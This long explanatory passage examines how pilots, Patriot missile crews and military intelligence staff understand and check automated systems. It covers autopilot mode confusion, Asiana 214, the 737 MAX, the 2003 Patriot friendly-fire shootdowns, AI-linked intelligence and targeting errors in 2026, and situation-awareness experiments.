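- Levelling off → pilot changes how the aircraft climbs → no limit

The captain's climb takes the two versions through these steps:

| Event | Pilot's model | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Captain sets 5,000 feet | Limit set | Armed |
| Captain presses the airspeed button | Limit set | Armed |
| Aircraft comes near 5,000 feet | Limit set | Levelling off |
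| Captain turns the vertical speed wheel | Limit set | No limit |
| Aircraft reaches 5,000 feet | Holding altitude | No limit, still climbing |

The two versions don't differ in any important way during the first three events, because the aircraft will stop at 5,000 feet whether the autopilot is armed or already levelling off. The difference becomes important when the captain turns the wheel, which a few seconds earlier would only have changed the rate of climb.

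The panel did show the change, as one small window went from "ALT" to blank and another displayed the name of the new mode. But nobody can read a display in a tenth of a second, so the captain could have avoided the mistake only by knowing beforehand that it was possible. General knowledge of the autopilot might not have been enough. As Rushby points out, a pilot could know all about the levelling-off mode and still think of it as the way the autopilot carries out the limit he has set. The captain needed to know specifically that changing the climb during those few seconds removes the limit.

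### Finding mismatches by computer

Test pilots can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences of events. Rushby therefore used model checking, in which a program explores every state a simplified system can reach. He described the autopilot with two variables, its current mode and whether the capture was armed. A third variable recorded whether the pilot expected the climb to stop. He then wrote a rule for each event and a condition that should always hold:

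pilot expects a limit = capture is armed OR autopilot is levelling off

The program, Murphi, applied the rules in different orders and searched for a state that broke the condition. It found one in 0.24 seconds on a late-1990s computer and printed the events that led to it, which were the captain's mistake without the irrelevant steps: arming the capture, coming near the target, and selecting vertical speed.

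Repairing the design was harder. Palmer and the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson had already found the problem by hand. They had suggested keeping the capture armed until the aircraft was holding its altitude, but warned that this might disrupt other functions. When Rushby made that change, Murphi found a new mismatch. A pilot who paused the climb by pressing altitude hold would now cancel the capture without expecting to. Rushby reversed that part of the repair, and Murphi found another mismatch. A pilot who pressed the capture button again during the levelling-off would expect to cancel the capture, but the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button at that stage, and Murphi found nothing wrong with the final model, which had just seven reachable states.

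Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that flipped the pilot's belief at random, and the mismatches came back. He then gave the panel a light that showed whether the capture was armed, and had the pilot look at it before every action. The pilot could again predict the result of each action, so in this design a display made up for poor memory.

The method covers only part of the problem. Rushby built his model to explain the technique and did not know whether it matched the real autopilot. Anyone using the method also has to guess what pilots believe, and the program cannot predict whether a tired pilot will look at the light. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby combined the technique with simulation in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (2013) to look for surprises early in design.

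Rushby suggested that an airline could check whether the beliefs its manual encourages would keep a pilot out of trouble. It could also test the mental model that suits one aircraft against another aircraft, to see what pilots changing types most need to learn. He also suggested that a designer might conclude a system is too complicated to operate reliably if even the simplest adequate model of it has a great many states.

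### What pilots knew about their own aircraft

Nadine Sarter and David Woods's best-known experiment examined what pilots believed about the flight management system, the computer that stores the route and guides the aircraft along it. In the study, reported in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), 20 airline pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their conversion course. An instructor acted as the second pilot and the air traffic controller, and the researchers built situations into the flight to expose particular gaps in the pilots' knowledge.

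Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. But more than 14 fell short on seven less familiar tasks, several of which could matter in an emergency.

One question was how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. The autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers automatically, pushes them forward to takeoff power and keeps driving them until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. A pilot who abandons the takeoff at 40 knots must therefore disconnect it, or the levers will move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out that step. When prompted, three of them noticed the omission, and two others weren't sure but said they would hold the levers back by hand. Four pilots disconnected the autothrottle at once, though one of them thought this was simply standard procedure and gave the right answer without knowing what the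 step prevented.

The researchers also asked the pilots how to leave the automatic approach mode after the aircraft had locked on to the radio beams that guide it to the runway. A controller might tell them to do this at short notice to avoid another aircraft. Only three pilots could name all three ways of doing it. Seven could name none, and another seven named at least one method that would not have worked.

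Later the researchers switched off the glideslope, the beam that marks the correct angle of descent. Its indicator disappeared from the main display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice even though they were looking at that display. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to indicate a failure.

Experience helped mainly with things pilots did often. Five of the six trainees at some point entered a new target and forgot to switch on the mode that would use it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Other gaps in pilots' knowledge remained after years of flying because the situations that would have exposed them hardly ever occurred, and one pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

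Some pilots could recite how the autothrottle behaved on takeoff but did not apply this knowledge when they had to abort a takeoff. Sarter and Woods called this inert knowledge and argued that trainers should teach facts in the situations where pilots will need them. Bainbridge had made much the same complaint about classroom theory for plant operators.

These figures measure gaps in knowledge, not the rate of error in service. The pilots were volunteers who flew without their usual colleagues and described some emergency actions instead of performing them. The researchers also chose the situations because they expected trouble. Still, similar problems appeared in simulator tests of the Airbus A320, a more advanced design. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Woods and Sarter (1997) called automation surprises symptoms of a mismatch between the capabilities of people and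 machines.

### Looking at a mode without acting on it

A pilot who misses a mode change may not have looked at the display, or may have looked and not understood it. To tell these apart, Sarter, Randall Mumaw of Boeing and the psychologist Christopher Wickens used an eye tracker to record where pilots looked during a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles, then tested what the pilots knew about the modes. The pilots were ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400.

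*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman, 2023) describes a study of 20 pilots. During the cruise, the researchers put the aircraft into a mode that would hold its altitude when it was due to descend. A label on the main display named the mode. Four pilots corrected it in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the label but did nothing. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why it hadn't.

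The nine pilots apparently saw the label but didn't understand what it implied, which means they had reached the first level of situation awareness but not the second. Mumaw and Billman are cautious about this interpretation, because a person can look at a display without taking it in. The knowledge test gives it some support, as it revealed gaps in the pilots' understanding of the more complicated modes. Across the whole flight, pilots paid far more attention to basic readings such as speed and altitude than to the labels that showed what the automation was doing. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected had engaged.

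### How often surprises happen

In 1989 Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation for NASA, reported that the automation still surprised 55 per cent of the Boeing 757 pilots he surveyed after more than a year on the aircraft. Australian investigators put a similar question to 1,268 pilots in the late 1990s, and 61 per cent agreed that some things still took them by surprise.

The best estimate of how often automation surprises pilots comes from *Automation Surprise* (2017), for which Robert de Boer and Karel Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots. Each pilot experienced about three surprises a year. For a pilot who makes 300 flights a year, that would be one flight in a hundred, and an airline with 2,000 pilots would have about 6,000 surprises a year. Fewer than one in ten of the cases that de Boer and Hurts reviewed put the aircraft into an undesirable state.

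Pilots can report only the surprises they noticed and remember, so the true number may be higher. The low rate of harm is also partly due to the crews. Woods and Sarter found that pilots and airlines had developed many ways to work around awkward automation, including personal tricks, cautionary notes and rules against using certain features.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul struck the seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The weather was clear and nothing on the aircraft had failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report in 2014.

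The captain at the controls had almost 10,000 flying hours, but he had previously flown the A320 and was still training on the 777. The instructor beside him was on his first trip in that role. The airport's glideslope was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye and from the lights beside the runway. They came in too high.

To descend faster, the captain selected a mode called flight level change. In this mode the autothrottle holds thrust fixed while the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. The mode takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has set, and they had set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that, so it began to climb. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

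These actions were natural, but together they left nothing controlling the speed. Moving the levers by hand put the autothrottle into a mode labelled HOLD, in which it leaves them where they are. The autopilot, which would have controlled speed by raising or lowering the nose, was off. The display still showed the crew's chosen speed of 137 knots.

Normally, if the 777's autothrottle is armed but inactive and the aircraft becomes too slow, the autothrottle activates and adds thrust. It does not do so in HOLD mode. The captain told investigators that he had expected the automation to keep the aircraft from getting too slow, as it would have done on the A320. Rushby had suggested looking for such mismatches by checking a pilot's mental model of the old aircraft against the new aircraft, though his example was a move from the A320 to the A340.

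The flight directors, which display steering guidance to each pilot, were another trap. The autothrottle would have gone back to controlling speed if both had been off at the same moment, but the instructor's stayed on when the captain's was off.

None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD. At 500 feet the speed was correct but still falling, the engines were idling and the aircraft was descending much too fast, so under Asiana's rules the crew should have abandoned the landing. They recognised the danger at about 200 feet and tried to climb away below 100 feet, too late to recover. The speed fell to about 103 knots.

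The Board said the probable cause was the crew's mismanagement of the descent, their accidental loss of automatic speed control, their poor monitoring of airspeed, and their delay in abandoning the landing. One contributing factor was the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which the Board said Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The others were confused communication between the pilots, too little training in visual approaches, weak supervision by the instructor, and fatigue.

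Boeing rejected the finding about its design, pointing out that the same system had completed more than 55 million safe landings across several types of aircraft. Designers had offered a similar defence in the 1990s, telling Woods and Sarter that a system involved in an accident had "performed as designed". Boeing had also been warned about the missing protection, which an FAA test pilot noticed in 2010 during trials of the 787, an aircraft with similar logic. European regulators recommended removing such exceptions, but Boeing kept the 787's and described it in the manual.

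Boeing's specialists had considered how to teach flight level change. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a presentation about a training project for the 757 and 767, uses it as the example of a mode that pilots should understand. The planned material would cover why the mode exists, how it works, when to use it and how it can lead a pilot into a trap.

Better knowledge of HOLD would probably have saved the aircraft, but so would a routine check of the airspeed. The captain's false belief mattered partly because it gave him less reason to check.

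### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people: Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both had a flight-control function called MCAS, which lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals with the FAA's agreement. The company reasoned that pilots would rarely encounter it, and that if it misbehaved they would treat it as a runaway trim motor, a known fault for which the existing procedure was to switch off the electric trim.

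On both flights a sensor gave false readings from about the moment of takeoff. The control column shook to warn of a stall, and the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed about speed and altitude. Once the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. It stopped when a pilot trimmed the nose up, then started again five seconds after the pilot released the trim switch, so it looked little like the continuous runaway that pilots had practised.

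The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of how pilots would respond had reproduced the movement of the trim but not the sensor failure that caused it. The test pilots therefore did not have to deal with the shaking control column and other alerts at the same time. The results supported the assumption that crews would recognise the problem and respond in time.

The pilot and journalist William Langewiesche argued in the *New York Times Magazine* that year that competent pilots would have coped. Some evidence supports this view. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim and completed the flight. The Ethiopian crew left the engines at takeoff power, which let the speed build up. The NTSB later complained that Ethiopia's final report included too little about the crew's performance.

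Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, gave the best-known reply. After trying the failure in a simulator, he told Congress that even knowing what was coming, he could see how crews would run out of time. The Lion Air crew that survived also had a third pilot in the cockpit. The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, as Boeing had reminded airlines to do after the first crash, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel. They restored the electric trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

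A better crew might have survived, but Boeing's safety case was still flawed because it depended on what ordinary crews would do amid all the alarms. Knowing about MCAS would have helped the pilots understand the nose-down movements, but it would not have made the trim wheel easier to turn. Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing made MCAS compare two sensors, limited it to one activation per event and kept its force within what a pilot could overcome with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training.

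### Simpler modes, better displays or more teaching

In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, Mauro traces most surprises to either a poor mental model of the automation or poor information about what it is doing. He argues that each cause needs its own remedy. Designers can also remove the behaviour that causes the surprise.

Simpler modes give pilots less to learn and remember. If the 777's autothrottle had activated itself in every mode, the captain would have been right about it. After the crash, the NTSB asked Boeing to develop a change that would protect the aircraft's speed in HOLD. But Rushby's repairs show that a change can create a new surprise, and most modes exist because someone wanted what they do. The US completed new standards for flight guidance systems in 2006, too late to shape the 777, which entered service in 1995. Airlines can also simplify by forbidding certain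 modes, but pilots who enter a forbidden mode by accident may then know even less about it.

Mumaw argued in 2000 that training was the quicker remedy because existing aircraft would stay in service for decades. Software can now change faster than that. In November 2025, regulators ordered airlines to change the software or hardware of a flight-control computer on about 6,000 aircraft after a JetBlue A320 pitched down without command. Airlines made the change on most of them within days. For most of the fleet, the change restored an earlier software version that regulators had already approved, but a new mode design would need much more testing.

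A better display can help a pilot who understands the automation but has lost track of its current state, like Rushby's forgetful pilot. It helps less when the pilot reads a label without knowing what it means, as some of the 747 pilots seem to have done. Instead of a label, a display could show the consequence, for example that the aircraft will not descend at the planned point or that nothing is controlling its speed. The low-speed warning on Asiana 214 sounded only about 11 seconds before impact, and the NTSB asked the FAA to look into earlier warnings.

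*Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (Michael Feary and colleagues, 1998) reports an experiment in which three groups of airline pilots flew a complete simulated flight. One group had no special preparation, and another first took a course on the logic of the aircraft's vertical guidance. The third took the course and also had a display that described what the aircraft was doing instead of giving the usual names of control modes. The course improved performance, and adding the new display improved it further. This is good evidence that teaching pilots how automation works can help them use it. The experiment doesn't show how well the display would have worked alone, since nobody used it without the course, or how long the benefit lasted.

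Mumaw found that courses for pilots moving to automated aircraft explained how to operate the modes but not why they existed or when to use them. Pilots learned a small set of procedures but had no framework for predicting what the system would do next. He wanted them to have a "simple but complete" mental model. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they did not have time to teach one. Some taught a few basic modes and expected pilots to learn the rest in service. When teaching methods improved, competitive pressure led airlines to shorten the course instead of teaching more.

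A 2020 NASA report on training pilots to monitor concludes that telling them to pay closer attention will not work, since attention can decline in as little as 15 minutes. The report describes monitoring as making sense of a situation. Skilled pilots use their knowledge to predict what each instrument should show, and they investigate when a reading differs. On this view, teaching pilots how the automation behaves also makes them better at monitoring it. The report recommends cycles in which pilots learn a concept, prepare for a flight, fly it in a simulator and discuss it afterwards. It calls this method promising for this kind of learning, and the evidence supports that description.

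Airlines still rely on a second pilot to catch what the first one misses, although this did not prevent the crash of Asiana 214. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flies alone. In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that, with current cockpits, it could not establish that this would be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls. Its concerns included fatigue, a pilot falling ill, and the loss of cross-checking between pilots.

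## Patriot crews in 2003 and AI-assisted targeting in 2026: checking a machine's judgement in war

In the first weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews with Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two aircraft from their own side, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Both times a computer had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile, and soldiers had moments to decide whether to believe it. The crew of Asiana 214 could have discovered their mistake by looking at the airspeed, but the Patriot crews had no comparable instrument. Nearly everything they knew about the target came from the system they were supposed to be checking.

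### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control van. An officer and an assistant in the van watch the radar display, and a third soldier handles communications. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The Army first used Patriot in the 1980s as a defence against aircraft, and later upgrades let it shoot at short-range ballistic missiles as well.

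When the radar picks up an object, the computer compares its flight path with stored descriptions of threats and displays a symbol showing how it has classified the object. The battery also sends an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code. The crew add whatever they know from other sources and apply their rules of engagement. They can still abort a missile after launch.

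John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators had few other ways to influence an engagement in automatic mode. The Army took the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that would have intercepted them at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and a computer has more chances to mistake one object for another.

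### The Tornado

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, describes how the Tornado was shot down while returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, a symbol on the crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, was coming straight at them. The object did not answer the IFF query. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator.

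The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types in use worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the Army should have used much narrower criteria, based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The most likely cause was a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. Ground staff had found the equipment working before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, which the battery had not loaded, though a power failure might have prevented that reply too. The missing reply could not independently confirm the computer's classification, because the computer had already counted it towards that classification.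 It also did not show that the aircraft was hostile, since a friendly aircraft with a failed transmitter would not reply either.

The battery did not have the wider air picture because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew had no data link of their own and reached their battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a crew that could see more of the surrounding airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft without a working IFF.

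Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence puts it at about a minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two accounts may count from different moments. A short delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because its flight path was changing and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It taught them to recognise threats in general, but taught them little about Iraq's weapons or false alarms.

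A crew who knew how loose the criteria were would have had a reason to hesitate, but a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed their radar while they waited.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. The condition for firing was then:

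launch = automatic mode AND launcher ready AND target classified as a missile

In early April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile on the radar. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's control centre, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare, but the other two conditions for firing were already met. His order met the third, and the first available launcher fired. The missile used its own seeker for the last part of its flight, and while searching for the nonexistent ballistic missile, it found the F/A-18.

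The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. This was mode confusion, as on Asiana 214. The commanders' improvised safeguard also made the mistake easier, because it meant that an order that sounded like preparation had the effect of an order to fire.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight and doubted that the crew ever knew for certain what they had hit. The Air Force then barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence.

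### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined the whole campaign. Its full report is classified, but in a public summary the board (2005) called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage.

The Board counted three friendly-fire incidents. In the third, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked a US fighter, and the pilot bombed the radar. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* also describes this incident. The Board found that the encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that American air-defence systems shared much less information than people assumed,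 so a battery could be "very much alone".

Its third criticism was that Patriot's largely automatic way of working suited a heavy missile attack and was a poor match for this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Some simple arithmetic shows why this matters. US crews made 11 engagements, so:

share of engagements that were correct = 9 ÷ 11 ≈ 82%

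The system made two mistakes in 41,000 flights, or roughly one in 20,000, but there were so few real missiles that nearly one engagement in five was against a friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the system had made the same two mistakes, 99.8 per cent of the engagements would have been correct. Whether a crew should trust the symbol on the display therefore depends partly on how many enemy missiles and friendly aircraft are in the sky, which the symbol does not show.

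### Crews who could run the console

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who was in charge of Army air defence, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried that the crews trusted automation absolutely.

Hawley traced the problem to decisions that others had made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but its developers never fully corrected this, and operators' training did not cover it. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 made the Army more confident in it. The Army then cut crews' training and put less experienced people in the van, although each upgrade had made the system more complicated.

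The Army also taught crews to fight an air battle much as it taught them to pack up and move the battery, by drilling a fixed sequence of steps. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) point out in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that a trainee could pass every separate task and still be "clueless" about the whole job. The Army's own board criticised the "rote drills" and judged Patriot too lethal for crews with so little training. These crews could work the console, but nobody had taught them when to doubt it. In Hawley's view, a system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever its rules about human control.

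Hawley called the crews' behaviour automation bias, which psychologists often treat as a weakness in the person at the controls. He was careful to say, though, that the crews had done what their Army training and commanders encouraged.

Training only partly explains the Patriot shootdowns. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses them as one of four cases to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. Hawley largely agrees. He complains that the Pentagon fixes a system's requirements at the start and leaves most of the testing until it is too late to change the design. Narrower classification criteria might have saved the Tornado without any change in the crew's training.

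### The training Hawley proposed

Hawley and colleagues wanted crews to spend far more time in deliberate practice, which means working through realistic scenarios with an expert who explains why each decision was good or bad. The scenarios would include surprises, but they warned against just adding the errors of 2003 to the syllabus, because crews would learn them as two more drills and be no better prepared for a different fault. Trainees also begin to game a scenario after about three runs, so trainers would need a steady supply of new ones.

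Crews would also learn how often the automation makes mistakes, what causes them and when they are most likely, so that they would trust the system in some situations and question it in others. The researchers were not sure that even well-prepared operators could do this, and called for experiments.

All this would take time. A US officer could qualify to supervise engagements after about eight months and an enlisted operator after about nine, though more than half of the enlisted operator's classroom course dealt with maintenance. An Israeli officer needed at least 31 months of training and service to do the same job. American air traffic controllers who handle aircraft between airports took 28 to 40 months to qualify. Other organisations thought similar work needed longer preparation, but the researchers did not compare how well the crews performed or claim that 31 months was the right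 figure.

### What the Army adopted

The Army changed the equipment first. A new setting called Weapon Safe makes operators consent to each engagement and ends the improvised use of standby. Hawley reported in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that units could also get extra training equipment. His team had tested deliberate practice with crews from a working Patriot unit, with good results, but the article gives no figures, and the team was judging its own idea. The Army showed little interest in the teaching method, which Hawley thought mattered most.

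By 2017 the Army had added more checks on decisions to fire. Trainees practised incidents like those of 2003 and learned how to question the computer's classification. But Hawley found that courses were not much longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient.

He reports that when the Army tested new software it had written largely to correct the faults of 2003, crews still engaged friendly aircraft far too often. Their preparation had gone badly, with many of the old training problems, so the test is little evidence of how the proposed training would have worked. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

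For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019), Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators and had them rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked first, with an average score of 6.9 out of 8, followed by trouble putting critical information together and a poor grasp of one's own role in the battle.

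Automation bias came second to last, with a score of 3.0. Most of the soldiers said their training had stressed its dangers so heavily that they would not simply go along with the computer, but the most experienced specialists were more worried about it. Some soldiers knew which settings to change after a particular message but not what the change did to the system, and many had taught themselves the rest during deployments. The researchers recommended teaching operators why the system does what it does. Their evidence is opinions from a small group, so it can't show that such teaching would prevent a shootdown. The soldiers' complaint is, however, similar to Hawley's.

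### The case for letting the machine act

The military has good reason to automate missile defence, because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for a person to work through every step of an engagement. If dozens arrive together, a crew that examines each one may let some through. Hawley, for all his criticism, thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against such an attack. He also warns that operators can trust a system too little as well as too much.

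The Air Force's restriction after the F/A-18 shootdown shows the drawback of the opposite policy. Crews often can't get permission to fire before a ballistic missile hits, so Hawley considered Patriot effectively out of the fight. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that needed stopping. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, but it also expected future wars to be harder, with missiles and aircraft attacking at the same time.

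Bainbridge advised providing a reliable automatic response for failures that unfold in seconds. Patriot responded reliably to missiles but was less reliable at telling them from friendly aircraft. A crew with ten seconds can't make up for that by thinking carefully, so most of what they need to know has to be in their heads or on the display before the alarm. Someone has to tell them beforehand which friendly aircraft will pass overhead, which weapons the enemy has and what the computer tends to get wrong.

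### A false report about a Chinese ship

People who use AI to prepare intelligence or choose targets usually have more time than a Patriot crew, but they may know even less about where the machine's answer came from. Two cases from the US war with Iran in 2026 raised this problem, though it isn't clear how much the AI was to blame in either.

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September, describes how American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring. An intelligence report circulated across the US military had identified the ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials called off the operation after finding that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to the Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026),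 which summarises CNN's story. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment.

*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) notes that military aircraft were already in the air when the error came to light, and that CNN did not explain how anyone discovered it. A routine review may have caught the error, or someone may have happened to ask the right question. Only a catch by routine review would be evidence that the checks worked.

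Keating considers the case a textbook example of automation bias. That may be right, but confirming it requires knowing what the analyst did. The analyst may have accepted the chatbot's answer without looking at the evidence, or checked it against documents that were wrong. The people who received the report may not have known that a chatbot was involved.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating writes that outdated data in the targeting system was the likely cause. The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, command software that uses AI to help commanders gather intelligence and select targets. American forces struck about 1,000 targets that day, including the school, and Bloomberg reported that Maven had made the barrage possible.

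In October 2026 Keating still described Maven's part in the strike as an open question. Old data can mislead a targeting process even if the AI makes no error. Suppose a database lists a building as a barracks because of a photograph taken ten years ago, and a school has since moved in. Software that retrieved the entry correctly could still send a missile to the school, and so could an officer with a paper file. Maven may have made the mistake more likely by moving the entry quickly through a long list, or it might have happened with a slower process too.

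Palantir has since changed the software so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. The change suggests that the company saw a weakness, but it does not establish what went wrong at Minab.

### What the last person could have known

Jacquelyn Schneider, a researcher at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that even before AI, bad intelligence officers never asked where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing much less of the data behind it.

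Someone approving a strike or a boarding usually receives a conclusion, such as "barracks" or "nuclear components". To judge it, they need to know what was observed and when, who or what drew the conclusion from that observation, and whether any other evidence supports it. The date alone might stop a strike based on a ten-year-old photograph. For a ship's cargo, it helps to know whether the identification came from an inspection, a shipping document or a chatbot's reading of such a document. A second report adds no new evidence if its writer relied on the first, just as the Tornado's silence could not confirm a classification that was already based on that silence.

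A checker can also use knowledge that did not come through the machine. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer's warning of an American missile launch to be false. Petrov later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles than the handful the computer had reported. The warning system did not take this into account. Nobody approving a list of targets can know as much about every building on it, so they depend on the people and records behind each entry.

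The need for speed is a weaker excuse here than it was for the Patriot crews. Commanders can argue that hitting many targets at once keeps the enemy from recovering, and that planning such an attack requires software. But a school does not move, and the planners of a coordinated first strike have time to check targets beforehand, unlike a crew under attack. Spending an hour on the evidence for each of 1,000 targets would take 25 people one 40-hour week.

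## Does automation weaken the operator's understanding? Experiments and disputes

Experimenters can test how automation affects understanding by giving people the same job with more or less help from a machine, measuring what they know, and then making the machine fail. Accident investigators work backwards from a bad outcome, so they cannot show how much the same crew would have understood with less automation. On average, the experiments have found that more automation makes people somewhat less aware of the situation and worse at taking over. But in the best-known test on professional operators, awareness rose with automation, and researchers still disagree about what that test measured.

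### Freezing the simulation

In the 1980s, Mica Endsley, who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, devised the most widely used measure of situation awareness (SA), the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), for fighter pilots. Experts work out what an operator needs to know to do the job, and the experimenter turns their list into questions. The experimenter then pauses a simulated shift at a moment the operator cannot predict and blanks the screens. The operator answers a few of the questions from memory, and the simulation resumes. Afterward, the experimenter marks the answers against the simulator's record of that moment.

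The questions cover all three levels of SA. These are typical of air traffic control, with equivalents for the hospital's computer hall:

| Level | Air traffic control | Computer hall |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perceiving | What is this aircraft's altitude? | How much water is flowing through the loop? |
| 2. Understanding | Which aircraft are not following their instructions? | Is the loop removing as much heat as the computers produce? |
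| 3. Projecting | Which aircraft will come too close together if they stay on course? | How long until the first computers switch off? |

Asking operators how aware they feel is much easier than testing their awareness, but it is unreliable because people who miss a reading usually don't know they missed it. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, cites her meta-analysis of 37 studies, which found a very poor correlation between people's ratings of their own situation awareness and objective measures of it.

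SAGAT has weaknesses. Nobody can freeze a real aircraft, and people who run realistic simulators often dislike interruptions. The questions can also change what they measure, because an operator who has just been asked about the water flow will probably watch the flow meter from then on. Blanking the screens also makes SAGAT partly a memory test. Karl might fail to recall a number he could have found on his panel in a second, and knowing where to look may be all his job requires. A rival method therefore leaves the screens on and measures how quickly operators answer.

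The experts who write the questions also decide in advance what matters. This works for faults they have thought of, but less well for the unforeseen faults that worried Vicente and Rasmussen, because the experts don't write questions about relations they don't expect to break.

### A navigator that stopped working

Endsley and Esin Kiris published the classic experiment in 1995. Their participants, who were students, made navigation decisions for a car journey. Some had the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. The experiment compared five ways of sharing the work:

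- Manual: the person decided without help.
- Decision support: the system made recommendations and the person chose.
- Consensual: the system chose, but acted only if the person agreed.
- Monitored: the system acted unless the person vetoed its choice.
- Full automation: the system decided and acted while the person watched.

Then the expert system failed, and the participants had to make the decisions themselves. Those who had worked with automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually, and low situation awareness was associated with slow decisions.

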